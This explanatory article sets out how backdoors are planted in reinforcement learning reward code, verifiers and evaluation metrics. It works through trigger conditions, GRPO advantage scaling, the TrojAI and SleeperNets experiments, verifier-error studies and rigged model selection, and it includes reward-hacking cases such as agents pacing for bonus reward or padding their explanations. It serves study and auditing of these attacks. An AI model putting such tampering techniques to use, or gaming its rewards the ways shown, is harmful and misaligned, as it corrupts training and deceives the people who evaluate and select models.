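# Backdoors in the Reward Functions and Evaluation Metrics of Reinforcement Learning Systems

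## Rewards, metrics and hidden triggers

A backdoor in a reward function or an evaluation metric is a hidden condition that someone has deliberately planted in the software that scores a reinforcement learning system. The software returns ordinary scores unless the condition is true. The altered scores then change either what the system learns or which of several trained systems people keep. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program acts, receives a number that rates the result, and adjusts itself to get higher numbers later. Engineers use it to train robots, game players and network controllers, and more recently to train language models to follow instructions and solve mathematical and programming problems. In all of these uses, software produces the number, and usually few people read its code.

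### The training loop

A reinforcement learning system consists of an agent, which learns, and an environment, which is everything the agent interacts with. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called a policy, which is usually a neural network. Training repeats one cycle, often millions of times. The agent receives an observation, such as the squares of a maze directly in front of it, and the policy turns it into an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the reward function computes a number, called the reward, for what just happened. After a batch of these steps, a learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make actions that led to high reward more probable.

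The algorithm tries to increase more than the next reward. Its target is the discounted return, a weighted sum of all the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and the discount rate $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. Suppose a maze gives a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. A ten-step route then has a return of $0.9^9$, about 0.39, and a twenty-step route has a return of about 0.14. Training therefore favours the shorter route, even without a rule about length. If the software wrongly gives a reward of 1 at step ten, it also raises the return of the nine earlier actions.

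For language models the cycle is often shorter. *ReSyn* (2026), a work on generating training problems automatically, describes one round: the training program draws a question, the model writes several candidate answers, a checking program marks each answer 1 or 0, and the update makes the answers marked 1 more likely and the others less likely. A common algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer with the rest of its group. In the form that Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) give in *Backdoors in RLVR*, the weight of answer $i$ in the update is

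$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. If four of eight answers pass, each passing answer gets a weight of 1. If only one passes, its weight is about 2.6. So when a checker wrongly accepts a single answer to a question that the model otherwise fails, that answer pulls harder on the policy than a right answer to a question of middling difficulty. An error in the checker can be rare and still matter.

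### Three kinds of reward function

The oldest kind is code that an engineer writes by hand for one task. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a controller for a communication network, with the reward

$$r_t = w_T T_t - w_L L_t - w_E E_t$$

where $T$ is throughput, $L$ is delay, $E$ is the cost of energy, and the three weights are the engineer's choice. If the weight on throughput is too large, the agent may push more data through while the worst delays grow past what the operator promised its customers. The average reward rises all the same.

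A verifier is a program that checks an answer, for example by running tests on code. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes how the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, proposed using test cases from the programming site LeetCode as the verifier for coding questions. A later reproduction of the model rewarded the format of an answer as well as its correctness.

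The third kind is a reward model, a neural network that learns to output rewards from human or machine preferences, typically records of which of two answers a rater preferred. Its parameters encode its rule, so there is no line of code to inspect for a hidden condition. Developers also combine these kinds. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the Qwen2.5-Math models learned from a pass-or-fail check combined with a score from a trained reward model. A reward function may therefore include a program, a network and the code that adds their outputs, and a hidden condition in any of these can change the reward.

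### What an evaluation metric does

An evaluation metric is a procedure that turns a model's behaviour on a test into a score for comparison. It can be a success rate over a thousand mazes or a judge, which is a language model that scores or ranks the outputs of other models. An attacker can poison the judge too. Bista distinguishes a reward, which is a signal for training the policy, from a metric, which is a claim about how good the result is. He counts confusing the two among the most common causes of bad research in the field.

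A metric has its effect through model selection. A person or a script uses it to choose among checkpoints (snapshots of the policy saved during training), configurations of the same method, and finished models, keeping the candidate with the highest score each time. If one checkpoint scores 81.2 and another 81.0, a hidden bonus of 0.3 points for the second reverses the choice without changing any parameter in either checkpoint. Such a bonus can only select behaviours that some candidate already has.

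The reward and the evaluation metric can share code. The test runner that serves as verifier during training is an obvious choice for the final evaluation, and if it is reused, one fault raises both scores. Bista recommends plotting task metrics that aren't part of the reward alongside the reward itself. This is sound advice, but it only works if the metrics come from separate code.

### Backdoors, triggers and the planter's two aims

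A backdoor is a deliberately planted behaviour that stays inactive until a particular condition or input pattern, called the trigger, activates it. Much of the literature calls backdoors "trojans". Inputs with the trigger are called triggered inputs, and all others are clean inputs. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) adds that the trigger must be rare in normal operation, because a common one would spoil ordinary performance and make users suspicious.

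*BehaviorGuard* (2026), a paper on defending agents while they run, distinguishes instant triggers, such as a three-by-three-pixel patch in the corner of the image, from sequential ones, such as a particular series of actions over four consecutive steps. A trigger in reward or metric code can be anything the code can read, including a file name or the date, even if the agent cannot observe it. But an agent meant to react to a signal later must be able to observe that signal during training, because a policy cannot tie its behaviour to something it never receives.

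The word "backdoor" can refer to a condition in the reward code, which exists before training starts, or to a learned reaction to a trigger, which is a property of the policy's parameters and exists only after training. The condition can produce the reaction but may not, for instance if the trigger rarely appeared during training. A condition in an evaluation metric only changes which model is selected and does not produce a new reaction in any model.

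*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) describes two aims of someone who plants a backdoor in an agent, attack success and attack stealth. An attack succeeds if the agent reliably takes the attacker's chosen action whenever the trigger appears, however bad the consequences. It is stealthy if the agent performs about as well on the ordinary task as an agent trained without tampering, measured by the gap between the two agents' returns on the untampered task. These aims conflict, since rewards that teach the planted action can also draw the agent away from the ordinary task. Someone who plants a backdoor in a metric has similar aims. They want the favoured model to win when the trigger is present and every other ranking to look reasonable.

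A competent attacker tries to make a backdoored model score well on clean inputs, so a good score on those inputs gives anyone approving the model very weak evidence that it has no backdoor.

### Four faults in one maze

Four faults are easy to confuse, and a maze example can show how they differ. The agent has to reach an exit and avoid a pit. The reward function is supposed to return 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else.

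A backdoor in the reward code for a maze task could return 1 for entering a pit and 0 for reaching the exit whenever a blue tile is in view. Most mazes have no blue tile, so the agent learns to find the exit, and its scores look fine. If blue tiles appear often enough during training, it also learns to walk into the pit when it sees one.

Poisoned training data can produce the same agent even when every line of the reward code is correct. For example, an attacker could add mazes to the training set that each contain a blue tile and have the label "exit" on the pit. When the agent reaches the pit, the reward function reads the label and returns 1, as its specification requires. Guo and colleagues planted a backdoor in language models by adding about two per cent poisoned training data, without changing the verifier.

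An honest bug can be the hardest of the four to tell from a backdoor. Suppose an older file format numbered the exit and the pit the other way round, and all the files in that format happened to contain a blue tile. A programmer wrote a branch that swapped the two numbers whenever a blue tile was present. Later a colleague converted the files but forgot to remove the branch, so the reward function now rewards the pit in every maze with a blue tile. The code may be identical to the malicious version, with only its history and the programmer's intention being different. Real bugs are often more mundane. Bista lists counters that carry over from one episode to the next, and position updates that run twice in a single step.

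In reward hacking, an agent earns reward through a flaw in the reward function without doing the intended task. Nobody has to plant the flaw, and exploiting it requires no trigger. Suppose a designer tries to speed up slow learning by adding 0.1 for every step that brings the agent closer to the exit, but forgets to subtract anything for a step back. With a discount rate of 0.99 and no time limit, an agent that paces back and forth forever collects a return of about 5. Walking ten steps straight to the exit yields less than 2, so the agent learns to pace. The flaw is visible on clean inputs, and the agent finds it because training reinforces whatever behavior scores well.

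These categories are harder to tell apart in practice than in the example. An attacker can disguise a backdoor as a forgotten branch of code, or leave a loophole open on purpose and call it an oversight. NIST reasonably excludes ordinary design flaws from its taxonomy of attacks, but an auditor who has just found a strange condition does not yet know whether it is a flaw or an attack.

Inspecting the trained agent also does not settle whether a behaviour was planted. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe persistent trouble in telling planted behaviour from the results of bad training. They also found "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses that models pick up from misleading regularities in their data. It is therefore sensible to establish what a condition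 does before asking about motive.

### Why someone would choose this code

NIST lists control of source code among an attacker's capabilities, and notes that this route to a backdoor matters especially when an organisation outsources its training. Within a training system's source code, the reward function and the evaluation metric appeal to attackers for several reasons.

A reward function may be only a few dozen lines in a large project, and those lines already contain special cases for time limits, invalid actions and badly formatted answers, so one more condition does not stand out. The short length also helps auditors, who can read fifty lines closely in an afternoon but cannot read the nine billion parameters of the largest models in the trojan detection programme. An attacker who plants a backdoor in a reward function therefore relies on nobody reading it, or on readers not checking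 the libraries it calls.

Rule-based rewards are also trusted. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes them as efficient, interpretable and less prone to reward hacking. That is fair as a comparison with learned reward models, but reward hacking involves loopholes that an agent stumbles on, and explicit rules offer no protection against a condition that a person wrote into the reward. People place similar trust in simulators, the programs that act as the environment during training. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) call simulators a security blind spot in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, and they planted a backdoor through one without altering or even observing the rewards. An audit that finds nothing wrong with the reward code therefore does not prove that the agent has no backdoor.

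A single edit to a verifier or metric can affect many models because teams reuse code. A team with a working verifier will import it into later runs, and other teams will copy it. A hidden condition in the verifier then reaches every model trained against that code while it is in place, and whoever planted it needs no further access. A shared metric spreads in the same way, and different teams using it will get the same false ranking and mistake their agreement for confirmation.

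Finally, a developer delivers the policy's parameters without the reward function, which stays on the training machines if anyone keeps it. Reese and colleagues point out that organisations that obtain a model from a vendor or a public repository often know little or nothing about how it was trained, which is why their programme concentrated on inspecting models after training. Such an inspection can at best find the effect of a backdoored reward. A backdoored metric leaves less to find, because the model selected with it may have been trained honestly, and the evidence is in the scores of the discarded candidates.

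## How a trigger in the reward function changes what an agent learns

Training favours actions that earn more reward, so a hidden condition in the reward code can change what an agent learns only by changing which action earns more. How much reward the attacker has to add or remove depends mostly on whether the agent can see the trigger.

### Visible and hidden triggers

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0.6, so the agent learns to choose A. An attacker who wants the agent to choose B inserts a line into the reward function that adds a bonus $b$ for choosing B whenever the trigger is present.

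If the agent can observe the trigger, it can learn to act differently on triggered and clean inputs. On triggered inputs, B earns $0.6 + b$, which exceeds A's reward of 1 when the bonus $b$ is above 0.4. On clean inputs, the rewards are unchanged, so the agent still chooses A. A bonus of 0.5 is enough for a working backdoor, and the resulting reward of 1.1 is hard to notice in a log.

Now suppose that only the reward code can read the trigger, for instance because it is a file name, and that it holds at a random 1% of steps. The agent cannot tell these steps from the others, so it learns from the average. B becomes the better choice only if

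$$0.6 + 0.01\,b > 1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad b > 40.$$

With a bonus that large, the agent chooses B on every input, including clean ones. This is a general loss of performance rather than a backdoor in the agent, because no signal switches the behaviour on or off. The log also contains rewards above 40, while no other reward exceeds 1.

The calculation assumes that the triggered steps are spread evenly through training and are unrelated to anything the agent sees, which is often not true in practice. If four fifths of the mazes with a blue tile come from the file with the special name, the agent can react to the tile instead, and a bonus just over 0.5 is enough. If the trigger is a date and the 1% of steps are the last 1% of training, every choice of B during that period earns the bonus, and a bonus above 0.4 starts to push the policy towards B on all inputs. How far the policy shifts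 depends on the length of the period and the size of the updates. The same condition early in training would probably do no lasting harm, since later updates would reverse its effect.

Many training programs clip rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. If the range is 0 to 1, the hidden trigger's bonus of 40 can raise B's reward only to 1 on triggered steps, so B averages 0.604 overall. The attacker can also cut A's reward to 0 on those steps, but that only lowers A's average to 0.99. For B to average more than A, the hidden trigger would have to be present on more than two sevenths of all steps, about 29%.

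A visible trigger can still work under the same clipping. A bonus alone can no longer raise B's reward above A's, because both are capped at 1. But if the attacker cuts A's reward to 0 on triggered inputs and leaves B's at 0.6, B has the higher reward on those inputs and every reward stays within the permitted range. Clipping is therefore a decent defence against rare hidden triggers but a poor one against visible triggers that replace one permitted reward with another. An auditor who searches the logs only for extreme rewards will miss these replacements.

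### Agents that walk into lava

TrojAI, the US intelligence programme on detecting backdoors, needed agents with known backdoors to test its detectors, and its evaluation team made them largely by altering rewards. In the final report of January 2026, Reese and colleagues call the reward the most important difference between a clean training environment and a tampered one, and say that changing the reward alone is often sufficient. *Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes the same environments more fully.

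In LavaWorld, the simplest of them, the agent starts in one corner of a grid and has to reach a green goal in the opposite corner. A line of deadly lava squares with a single gap crosses the grid, and the agent sees only the seven-by-seven block of squares in front of it. If it reaches the goal at step $t$ of a permitted $T$, it earns

$$R = 1 - 0.9\,\frac{t}{T}$$

and it earns 0 for everything else, so shorter routes pay better. The trigger is a change to the numbers that encode the agent's view, such as adding the same constant to all of them. When the trigger is present, entering lava earns a positive reward that shrinks with time, and reaching the goal earns 0.

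Both documents describe the altered reward this way in words, but the formula they print is different. It returns 0 for lava and $0.9\,t/T$ for the goal, which would teach an agent to arrive late. The trained agents do walk into lava, as the description implies. Evidently, a formula can differ from its description without anyone intending to deceive.

Ashcraft and colleagues trained each agent in ten copies of the environment at once, eight clean and two triggered. The agents they selected for analysis reached the goal in 98 to 99% of clean episodes and entered lava in 98% of triggered ones. These selected agents make the method look more reliable than it was. In a broader set of 450 tampered runs with varied triggers and settings, the agent learned the planted behaviour to a standard of 95% in 53.8% of runs.

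No maze produces the LavaWorld trigger naturally, which means an attacker has to intercept the data passing from the agent's sensor to its network. Randomized LavaWorld avoids this requirement by scattering ten lava squares at random, so that its trigger, a cross of five, can appear by chance. Reese and colleagues point out that planting such a trigger requires changing only the reward function. Once the agent has seen the cross, the altered reward function applies until the episode ends, and only the lava squares in the cross give a reward.

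Ashcraft and colleagues also placed a cross in or near the agent's view in the triggered copies, so that the agent would meet it often enough to learn the behaviour. Crosses rarely appear by chance. By a rough count, ten randomly placed squares on an eleven-by-eleven grid form one in fewer than one maze in a thousand. They think the agent might have learned the behaviour without this help, but they did not show it. An attacker who can edit only the reward would have to choose a more common pattern or wait much longer.

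The selected agents in this environment responded to the cross in 93% of triggered episodes, compared with 23 to 25% for untampered agents. But only 99 of 741 tampered runs (13.4%) reached the 95% standard on triggered episodes, while all 496 clean runs learned their task. On the ordinary task, 83.9% of the tampered runs reached 95%, so the tampered reward usually produced an agent that did its job well but had no reliable backdoor. An auditor who finds no backdoor in such an agent has learned little about the code that trained it, and the same code may produce a backdoor on the next run.

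In an easier task, a simulation with a wheeled robot, Ashcraft and colleagues reversed the reward when two wandering blocks held fixed positions around the robot, so that it drove to the hazard instead of the goal. This worked in all but one of 240 tampered runs. In a memory task with coloured walls, the agents at first also showed the planted behaviour when the wall colours only resembled the trigger. The team had to add clean training mazes with similar patterns to suppress this. If an attacker skipped this step, testers could expose the backdoor with patterns that resemble the trigger as well as with the exact trigger.

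Ashcraft and colleagues' method requires an altered reward to plant a backdoor, and they remark that one "seems to be mandatory." However, the attack described earlier, which used an untrusted simulator, did not alter the reward.

### Why a fixed bonus can fail

The two-action example leaves out the future. In most tasks an action also affects later rewards, and the algorithm counts those too.

TrojDRL, an early attack by Kiourti and colleagues on agents that play Atari games, ignored this. According to Rathbun and colleagues in *SleeperNets*, the attacker inserts the trigger at some training steps and replaces the reward there with +1 if the agent takes the planted action and −1 otherwise.

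Suppose that in some state the planted action ends the episode, while the alternative leads to an ordinary reward of 5 one step later. When the trigger is present, the planted action earns 1 and nothing more. The alternative earns −1 now and 5 at the next step, which at a discount rate of 0.9 is worth

$$-1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 3.5.$$

Training therefore favours the alternative, and the backdoor does not form. A larger constant would help here, because with ±3 the planted action is worth 3 and the alternative only 1.5.

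Rathbun and colleagues proved that no constant works for every task. In their counterexample, the alternative action leads to a state where the agent survives and collects the bonus $c$ at every step while the trigger stays present. With a discount factor of 0.9, those later bonuses are worth $9c$, so the alternative is worth $8c$ after the initial penalty, compared with $c$ for the planted action. Raising $c$ multiplies both values by the same factor, so the agent still prefers the alternative.

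A fixed bonus can also worsen the agent's performance on its ordinary task, which can expose the attacker. If the trigger appears at random in a share $\beta$ of steps, a longer route gives the agent more chances to earn the bonus. In a second counterexample, the agent learns to prefer a slow path to a fast one whenever the discount rate is above $1 - \beta$. At a discount rate of 0.99, this happens once the trigger appears in more than 1% of steps.

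*SleeperNets* replaces the constant with a reward that depends on later rewards. At a triggered step, the agent receives 1 for the planted action or 0 for any other, minus the discounted value of all later rewards. In the worked example, the alternative now earns −4.5 immediately and 4.5 in discounted later reward, for a total of 0, so the planted action is better with a total of 1.

The attack must also correct the reward for the preceding step. If the alternative carries no penalty in the ordinary task, the state is worth 4.5 to the agent without the trigger and 1 with it. Because of this drop, the agent would learn to avoid routes on which the trigger might appear. The attack therefore adds $0.9 \times (4.5 - 1) = 3.15$ to that step's reward, which cancels the drop exactly.

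Rathbun and colleagues derive a two-part guarantee from these corrections. Under the altered rewards, a policy is optimal on triggered inputs exactly when it always takes the planted action, and it is optimal on clean inputs exactly when it is optimal for the original task. The attacker's two aims, success and stealth, therefore no longer conflict. The proof assumes that the trigger never occurs naturally and that the attacker knows the value of every state. The guarantee does not apply if the learning algorithm does not reach an optimal policy.

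The experiments compared the adaptive reward with a version of TrojDRL that cannot override the agent's actions. In the table, success is the share of triggered inputs on which the agent took the planted action. Return is the agent's score on the ordinary task as a percentage of an untampered agent's score.

| Environment | Fixed bonus: success | Fixed bonus: return | Adaptive reward: success | Adaptive reward: return |
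|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merging | 57.2% | 91.4% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Robot car | 86.7% | 81.3% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Car racing | 73.0% | 26.6% | 100% | 97.0% |
| Bitcoin trading | 97.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Breakout | 99.8% | 97.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Q*bert | 98.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The fixed bonus did almost as well in half of the environments, so the proof shows what can go wrong for an attacker but is no reason to dismiss simple attacks. This matters for audits of reward code because a line in an ordinary reward function can easily add a fixed bonus but normally cannot add an adaptive one, since it runs at each step, before the later rewards exist. *SleeperNets* requires an attacker who can change the stored record of an episode, called the rollout buffer, after the episode ends.

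Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that the adaptive reward's corrections can grow without limit, and that a victim who scans for outliers may notice them. Clipping can also defeat them. Suppose an alternative to the planted action leads to two later rewards of 1, worth 1.71 at a discount rate of 0.9. The attack has to subtract 1.71, but a training program that clips rewards to between 0 and 1 changes that negative reward to 0, so the alternative is still worth 1.71 and the planted action only 1. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which both TrojDRL and *SleeperNets* fail under such clipping or normalisation. It also presents attacks that stay within an environment's natural reward limits, so clipping is not a complete defence.

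### Small changes spread over many rewards

Attackers can also avoid outliers by looking for the smallest reward changes that work. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this by altering stored rewards during training while leaving the recorded observations and actions unchanged. Their attacker first obtains a normal policy, then defines a target policy that copies it on clean inputs and takes a harmful action on triggered ones. Two networks compute small reward changes that make the target policy's action better than every other action by a chosen margin.

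The triggers were states that a normally trained agent rarely visits. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the trigger was a head angle between 3 and 4 degrees. For the two-legged Walker2D, it was a backward lean of more than 34 degrees. After training, the attacker activated the backdoor by changing the angle the agent observed. An untampered Hopper scored 3,486 with the true angle and 3,449 with the false one, so the false angle alone barely lowered its score.

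With a margin of 0.5, the tampered Hopper lost 2.18% of its score on clean inputs and 82.31% on triggered ones. With a margin of 0.25, Walker2D lost 4.59% and 71.27%. These margins suited the attacker best. Walker2D lost 25.57% on clean inputs at a margin of 0.5, and Hopper lost 23.42% at 0.1. A buyer would probably notice losses that large. The right margin differs from task to task, so a real attacker would need trial runs or luck to find it. Zhang and colleagues also concede that falling over is an easy behaviour to plant, and that they did not try to redirect an agent to a purposeful new task.

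In CartPole, a pole-balancing task, Zhang and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one that gives the maximum reward for the planted action in triggered states and the minimum for all other actions. On their measure of distortion, the simpler method scored 5.00 in triggered states and 1.99 over all states, while their own scored 1.64 and 1.58. Under their method, the triggered states don't stand out because the attack shifts rewards slightly almost everywhere. An auditor looking for a few suspicious rewards would probably miss it, but recomputing the stored rewards from the specification should reveal many small disagreements.

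### One false pass in a group of eight

With language models, the size of a planted reward often does not matter at all, because GRPO, the algorithm described earlier, rescales the rewards within each group of answers. If $k$ of $G$ answers pass and the rest fail, the weight of each passing answer in the update, which the literature calls its advantage, works out as

$$A_{\text{pass}} = \frac{1 - k/G}{\sqrt{(k/G)(1 - k/G)}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}.$$

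When only one answer in a group of eight passes, the group's mean reward is 0.125 and its standard deviation is about 0.331, so the passing answer's advantage is $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65. Each of the seven failures gets −0.38. In a group of sixteen, a single pass would get 3.87. For a given group size, a passing answer gets the largest advantage when it is the only one that passes.

If the hidden condition returned a reward of 100 instead of 1, the mean and standard deviation would grow by the same factor and the advantage would still be 2.65. The attacker therefore does not need an unusually large reward, and clipping rewards does not reduce the advantage. Some variants of GRPO do not divide by the standard deviation, so a larger reward does produce a larger advantage in those variants.

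Under the same formula, if all eight answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so an attacker can't plant a behaviour with a condition that accepts every answer to a triggered question. The condition must accept some answers in a group and reject others, for instance by accepting only those that recommend a particular product. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. The model still has to produce such an answer before the verifier can accept it. If one answer in a hundred shows the wanted behaviour, about 8% of groups of eight contain at least one, and training can reinforce the behaviour in those groups. If no answer ever shows the behaviour, training can't reinforce it.

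Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how much this starting frequency matters. They modified a correct checker for long decimal sums so that it also accepted any answer containing a chosen word, and trained two small language models against it for up to 500 steps. Gupta and Joshi cite resulting accuracies of 85.6% with the correct checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python".

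The trigger word also changed the rest of the models' answers. With "Certainly", they opened politely and then did mostly sound arithmetic, but with "python" they wrote imitation program code followed by an invented output. Egashira and colleagues explain the difference using conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that a correct checker would have given the answers containing the trigger. It is positive if those answers tend to be better than average. When they repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases, common phrases with a negative value led to collapse, and common phrases with a positive value led to a plateau below normal accuracy. Rare phrases with a negative value mostly disappeared before the model could exploit them.

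The checker's overall error rate was a poor predictor of how training turned out. In another test, Egashira and colleagues used a checker that accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the right one, and accuracy levelled off early. When they removed half of that interval, so that the checker accepted errors on one side only, it made fewer mistakes at the start of training but the outcome was worse. They also tried switching to the correct checker at every second step. This prevented the collapse, but the models usually kept the trigger behaviour and combined it with correct reasoning, so intermittent correct checking can restore accuracy without removing the backdoor.

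Unlike a blue tile, these triggers are in the model's answer. The model produces the trigger word itself and soon produces it everywhere, so the behaviour is never dormant. A dormant backdoor needs a trigger in the question combined with a condition on the answer. Egashira and colleagues did not test that combination, but their results are still relevant to it because the model also has to find the rewarded answer by sampling it.

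### Training against verifiers that are known to be wrong

In ordinary training, nobody can see how far a verifier's reward departs from the true reward. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where the true reward can be computed for every answer. A language model with four billion parameters has to explain why an access-control policy, a set of rules that allows or blocks an action, reached a decision, citing the features of the request that mattered. Because a request can take only 124,416 forms, a program can work out exactly which features those were.

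The researchers then degraded this exact verifier in seven ways and trained the same model against each version for 150 steps, while the exact verifier scored every answer in the background. The model's true score started at 0.731 and rose to 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs with the exact verifier.

One degraded verifier checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to explain the decision and did not penalise irrelevant ones. The reward it gave rose to 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667, so the run would have looked excellent from the training curve alone. The model had learned to add irrelevant features, and in one case it cited eight when only three determined the decision.

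A verifier that checked only whether the decision was right passed almost every answer, so rewards became uniform within groups and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. Random errors weakened the learning signal. When the verifier misread each feature with a probability of 5%, the true score still reached 0.821, but at 30% it ended at 0.641. Verifiers that got the level of the reward wrong but mostly ranked answers correctly did little or no harm.

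That harmless group includes a verifier from which the researchers had deleted one rule of the policy. Deleting the most consequential rule changes about 10% of all decisions, yet models trained with a rule missing ended at 0.875 and 0.840, level with the exact verifier. An average over all requests is a poor measure of performance on the requests that the missing rule governs, and an attacker planting an error would target such a narrow region.

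Arunkumar and colleagues could predict the type of failure before training. They gave each verifier pairs of prepared explanations and counted how often it scored the worse one higher. This happened in 50.4% of pairs for the verifier that checked only decisions, which is about chance, and in 20.8% for the one that ignored padding. They also measured whether each verifier's scores were too high or too low on average. At the same rate of misranking, verifiers that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low, since they reward something the model can learn to do more of.

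When the researchers repeated the work with other software and a second model, the padding verifier did harm in all ten runs, and in seven of them the harm exceeded two standard errors. The harm was much smaller than in the original setup (0.017 to 0.096, against 0.218), and five attempts to explain the gap failed, so only the direction of the effect looks dependable. The researchers modelled all seven verifiers on the shortcuts and mistakes of ordinary practice and planted no triggers, so the results concern careless design more than sabotage.

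### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when a rising reward goes together with falling correctness. Let $p$ be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, the probability of a right answer is $p(1-q)$. Suppose training raises acceptance from 50 to 60% while the wrong share grows from 20 to 40%. The reward has gone up by a fifth, and correctness has dropped from 40 to 36%. In general, correctness falls at any moment when

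$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p,$$

where the dots stand for rates of change. The left side is the correctness lost because accepted answers are shifting towards wrong ones, and the right side is the correctness gained because more answers pass.

Moya and colleagues trace the growth of $q$ to two causes. The first, hack bias, reinforces itself because wrong answers that pass contribute to each update in proportion to their share. The second, leakage, occurs when parameter changes that favor right answers over rejected ones make wrong accepted answers even more likely. Leakage can also have the opposite effect and outweigh hack bias. In a small simulated task, correctness fell throughout when half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. When 30% were wrong at the start, correctness rose and then fell, and when 10% were wrong, it kept improving. Rare false passes may therefore do no damage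 for a long time, or may never do any.

The researchers trained a language model to replace digits according to rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The exploit was easy to find because the model had first trained on example answers, 30% of which copied the hint. The experiment shows that a verifier can accept far more answers than are correct, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens.

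Their analysis also contains a negative result that matters more for audits. If the verifier is fixed, a monitor that uses only the record of a training run cannot tell whether all the accepted answers were right or some were wrong. This holds even if the record includes every prompt, answer, verdict and parameter, because nothing in it depends on the truth. The proof does not cover an auditor who reads the answers and judges them, since that judgement is new information. Auditing even some of the answers helps: when Moya and colleagues checked a random quarter of the accepted answers for correctness and used the results to correct the updates, the model reached 95.2% correctness on the digit task.

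### What a reward backdoor needs

The experiments suggest that a trigger in reward code must meet a few conditions before it can leave a backdoor in an agent. An auditor can look for each of them.

An altered branch of the reward function can change what an agent learns only if it runs during training. How often it runs varies greatly between attacks. Ashcraft and colleagues put the trigger in two of every ten environments, while *SleeperNets* succeeded with triggers in 0.5% of steps or fewer. Counting how often each branch of the reward code ran therefore shows which conditions could have affected the agent. A branch that never ran had no effect on this agent, but it could still affect one trained in a later run. If a rare branch ran far more often than the task would naturally trigger it, someone or something was supplying the trigger, and the training data or the environment needs to be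 checked too.

An agent can learn to react to a trigger only if it observes the trigger or something correlated with it. A condition on a file name or a date cannot by itself teach such a reaction, but it can change the agent's behaviour in all situations if it holds for a stretch near the end of training. An auditor can list everything the reward function reads and compare it with what the agent observes.

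To change what the agent learns, an altered reward must still change the ranking of the actions after the training program has clipped and normalised it and combined it with later rewards. The raw size of a reward is therefore a poor guide to its danger. A bonus of 40 may be harmless after clipping, while a change from 0 to 1 may be decisive after normalisation within a group of eight.

The agent also has to try the rewarded behaviour sometimes in the triggered situation. A robot that explores at random will eventually step into the lava, but a language model may never write the answer that a hidden condition rewards unless earlier training has made it possible. Sampling a few thousand answers from the starting model gives a rough idea of which rewarded answers it could have produced during training. If a data set introduced the behaviour shortly before the reward began to favour it, that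 would be a strong reason for suspicion.

Finally, the agent must still learn the ordinary task, or its poor results will expose the attacker. The simplest way to ensure this is to return correct rewards on nearly all inputs, so that the reward function differs from a correct implementation only on a few inputs that lie close together. Tests on random inputs will mostly miss these differences, which is one reason for verifier fuzzing, which means running a verifier on many deliberately varied answers. The method of Zhang and colleagues produces the opposite pattern, with small differences on almost all inputs.

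## How a trigger in an evaluation metric decides which model is chosen

Unlike a reward, an evaluation metric usually isn't used to update the model during training, so a hidden condition in the metric has an effect only if some candidate model already has a feature that triggers it.

### Picking the highest score

Let $S_i$ be the honest score of candidate $i$ and $b_i$ the points that a hidden condition adds to it. The selected model is

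$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(S_i + b_i).$$

Adding the same bonus to every candidate's score doesn't change their ranking. For candidate B to overtake the leader A, the difference between their bonuses, $b_B - b_A$, must exceed A's lead before bonuses. The trigger must therefore be something that distinguishes B from A, such as its file name, a phrase in its answers or its output format.

Suppose A answers 820 of 1,000 test items correctly and B answers 800. A hidden condition that passes 21 of B's 200 wrong answers gives B a score of 821 and reverses the ranking. The standard error of the difference, which estimates how much the gap would vary between one random set of 1,000 items and another, is

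$$\sqrt{\frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{1000} + \frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{1000}} \approx 0.0175,$$

or 1.75 percentage points. The tampering moves the gap by 2.1 points, about 1.2 standard errors, so the change looks like noise.

The formula assumes that the two models took separate tests. When both take the same test, the standard error of the difference depends on how many items only one of them gets right, and it is often smaller. If only A is right on 60 items and only B on 40, the standard error is about 1 point, so A's 2-point lead without the trigger starts to look like more than chance. But the people choosing between the models see only the scores with the trigger, which put B ahead by 0.1 points.

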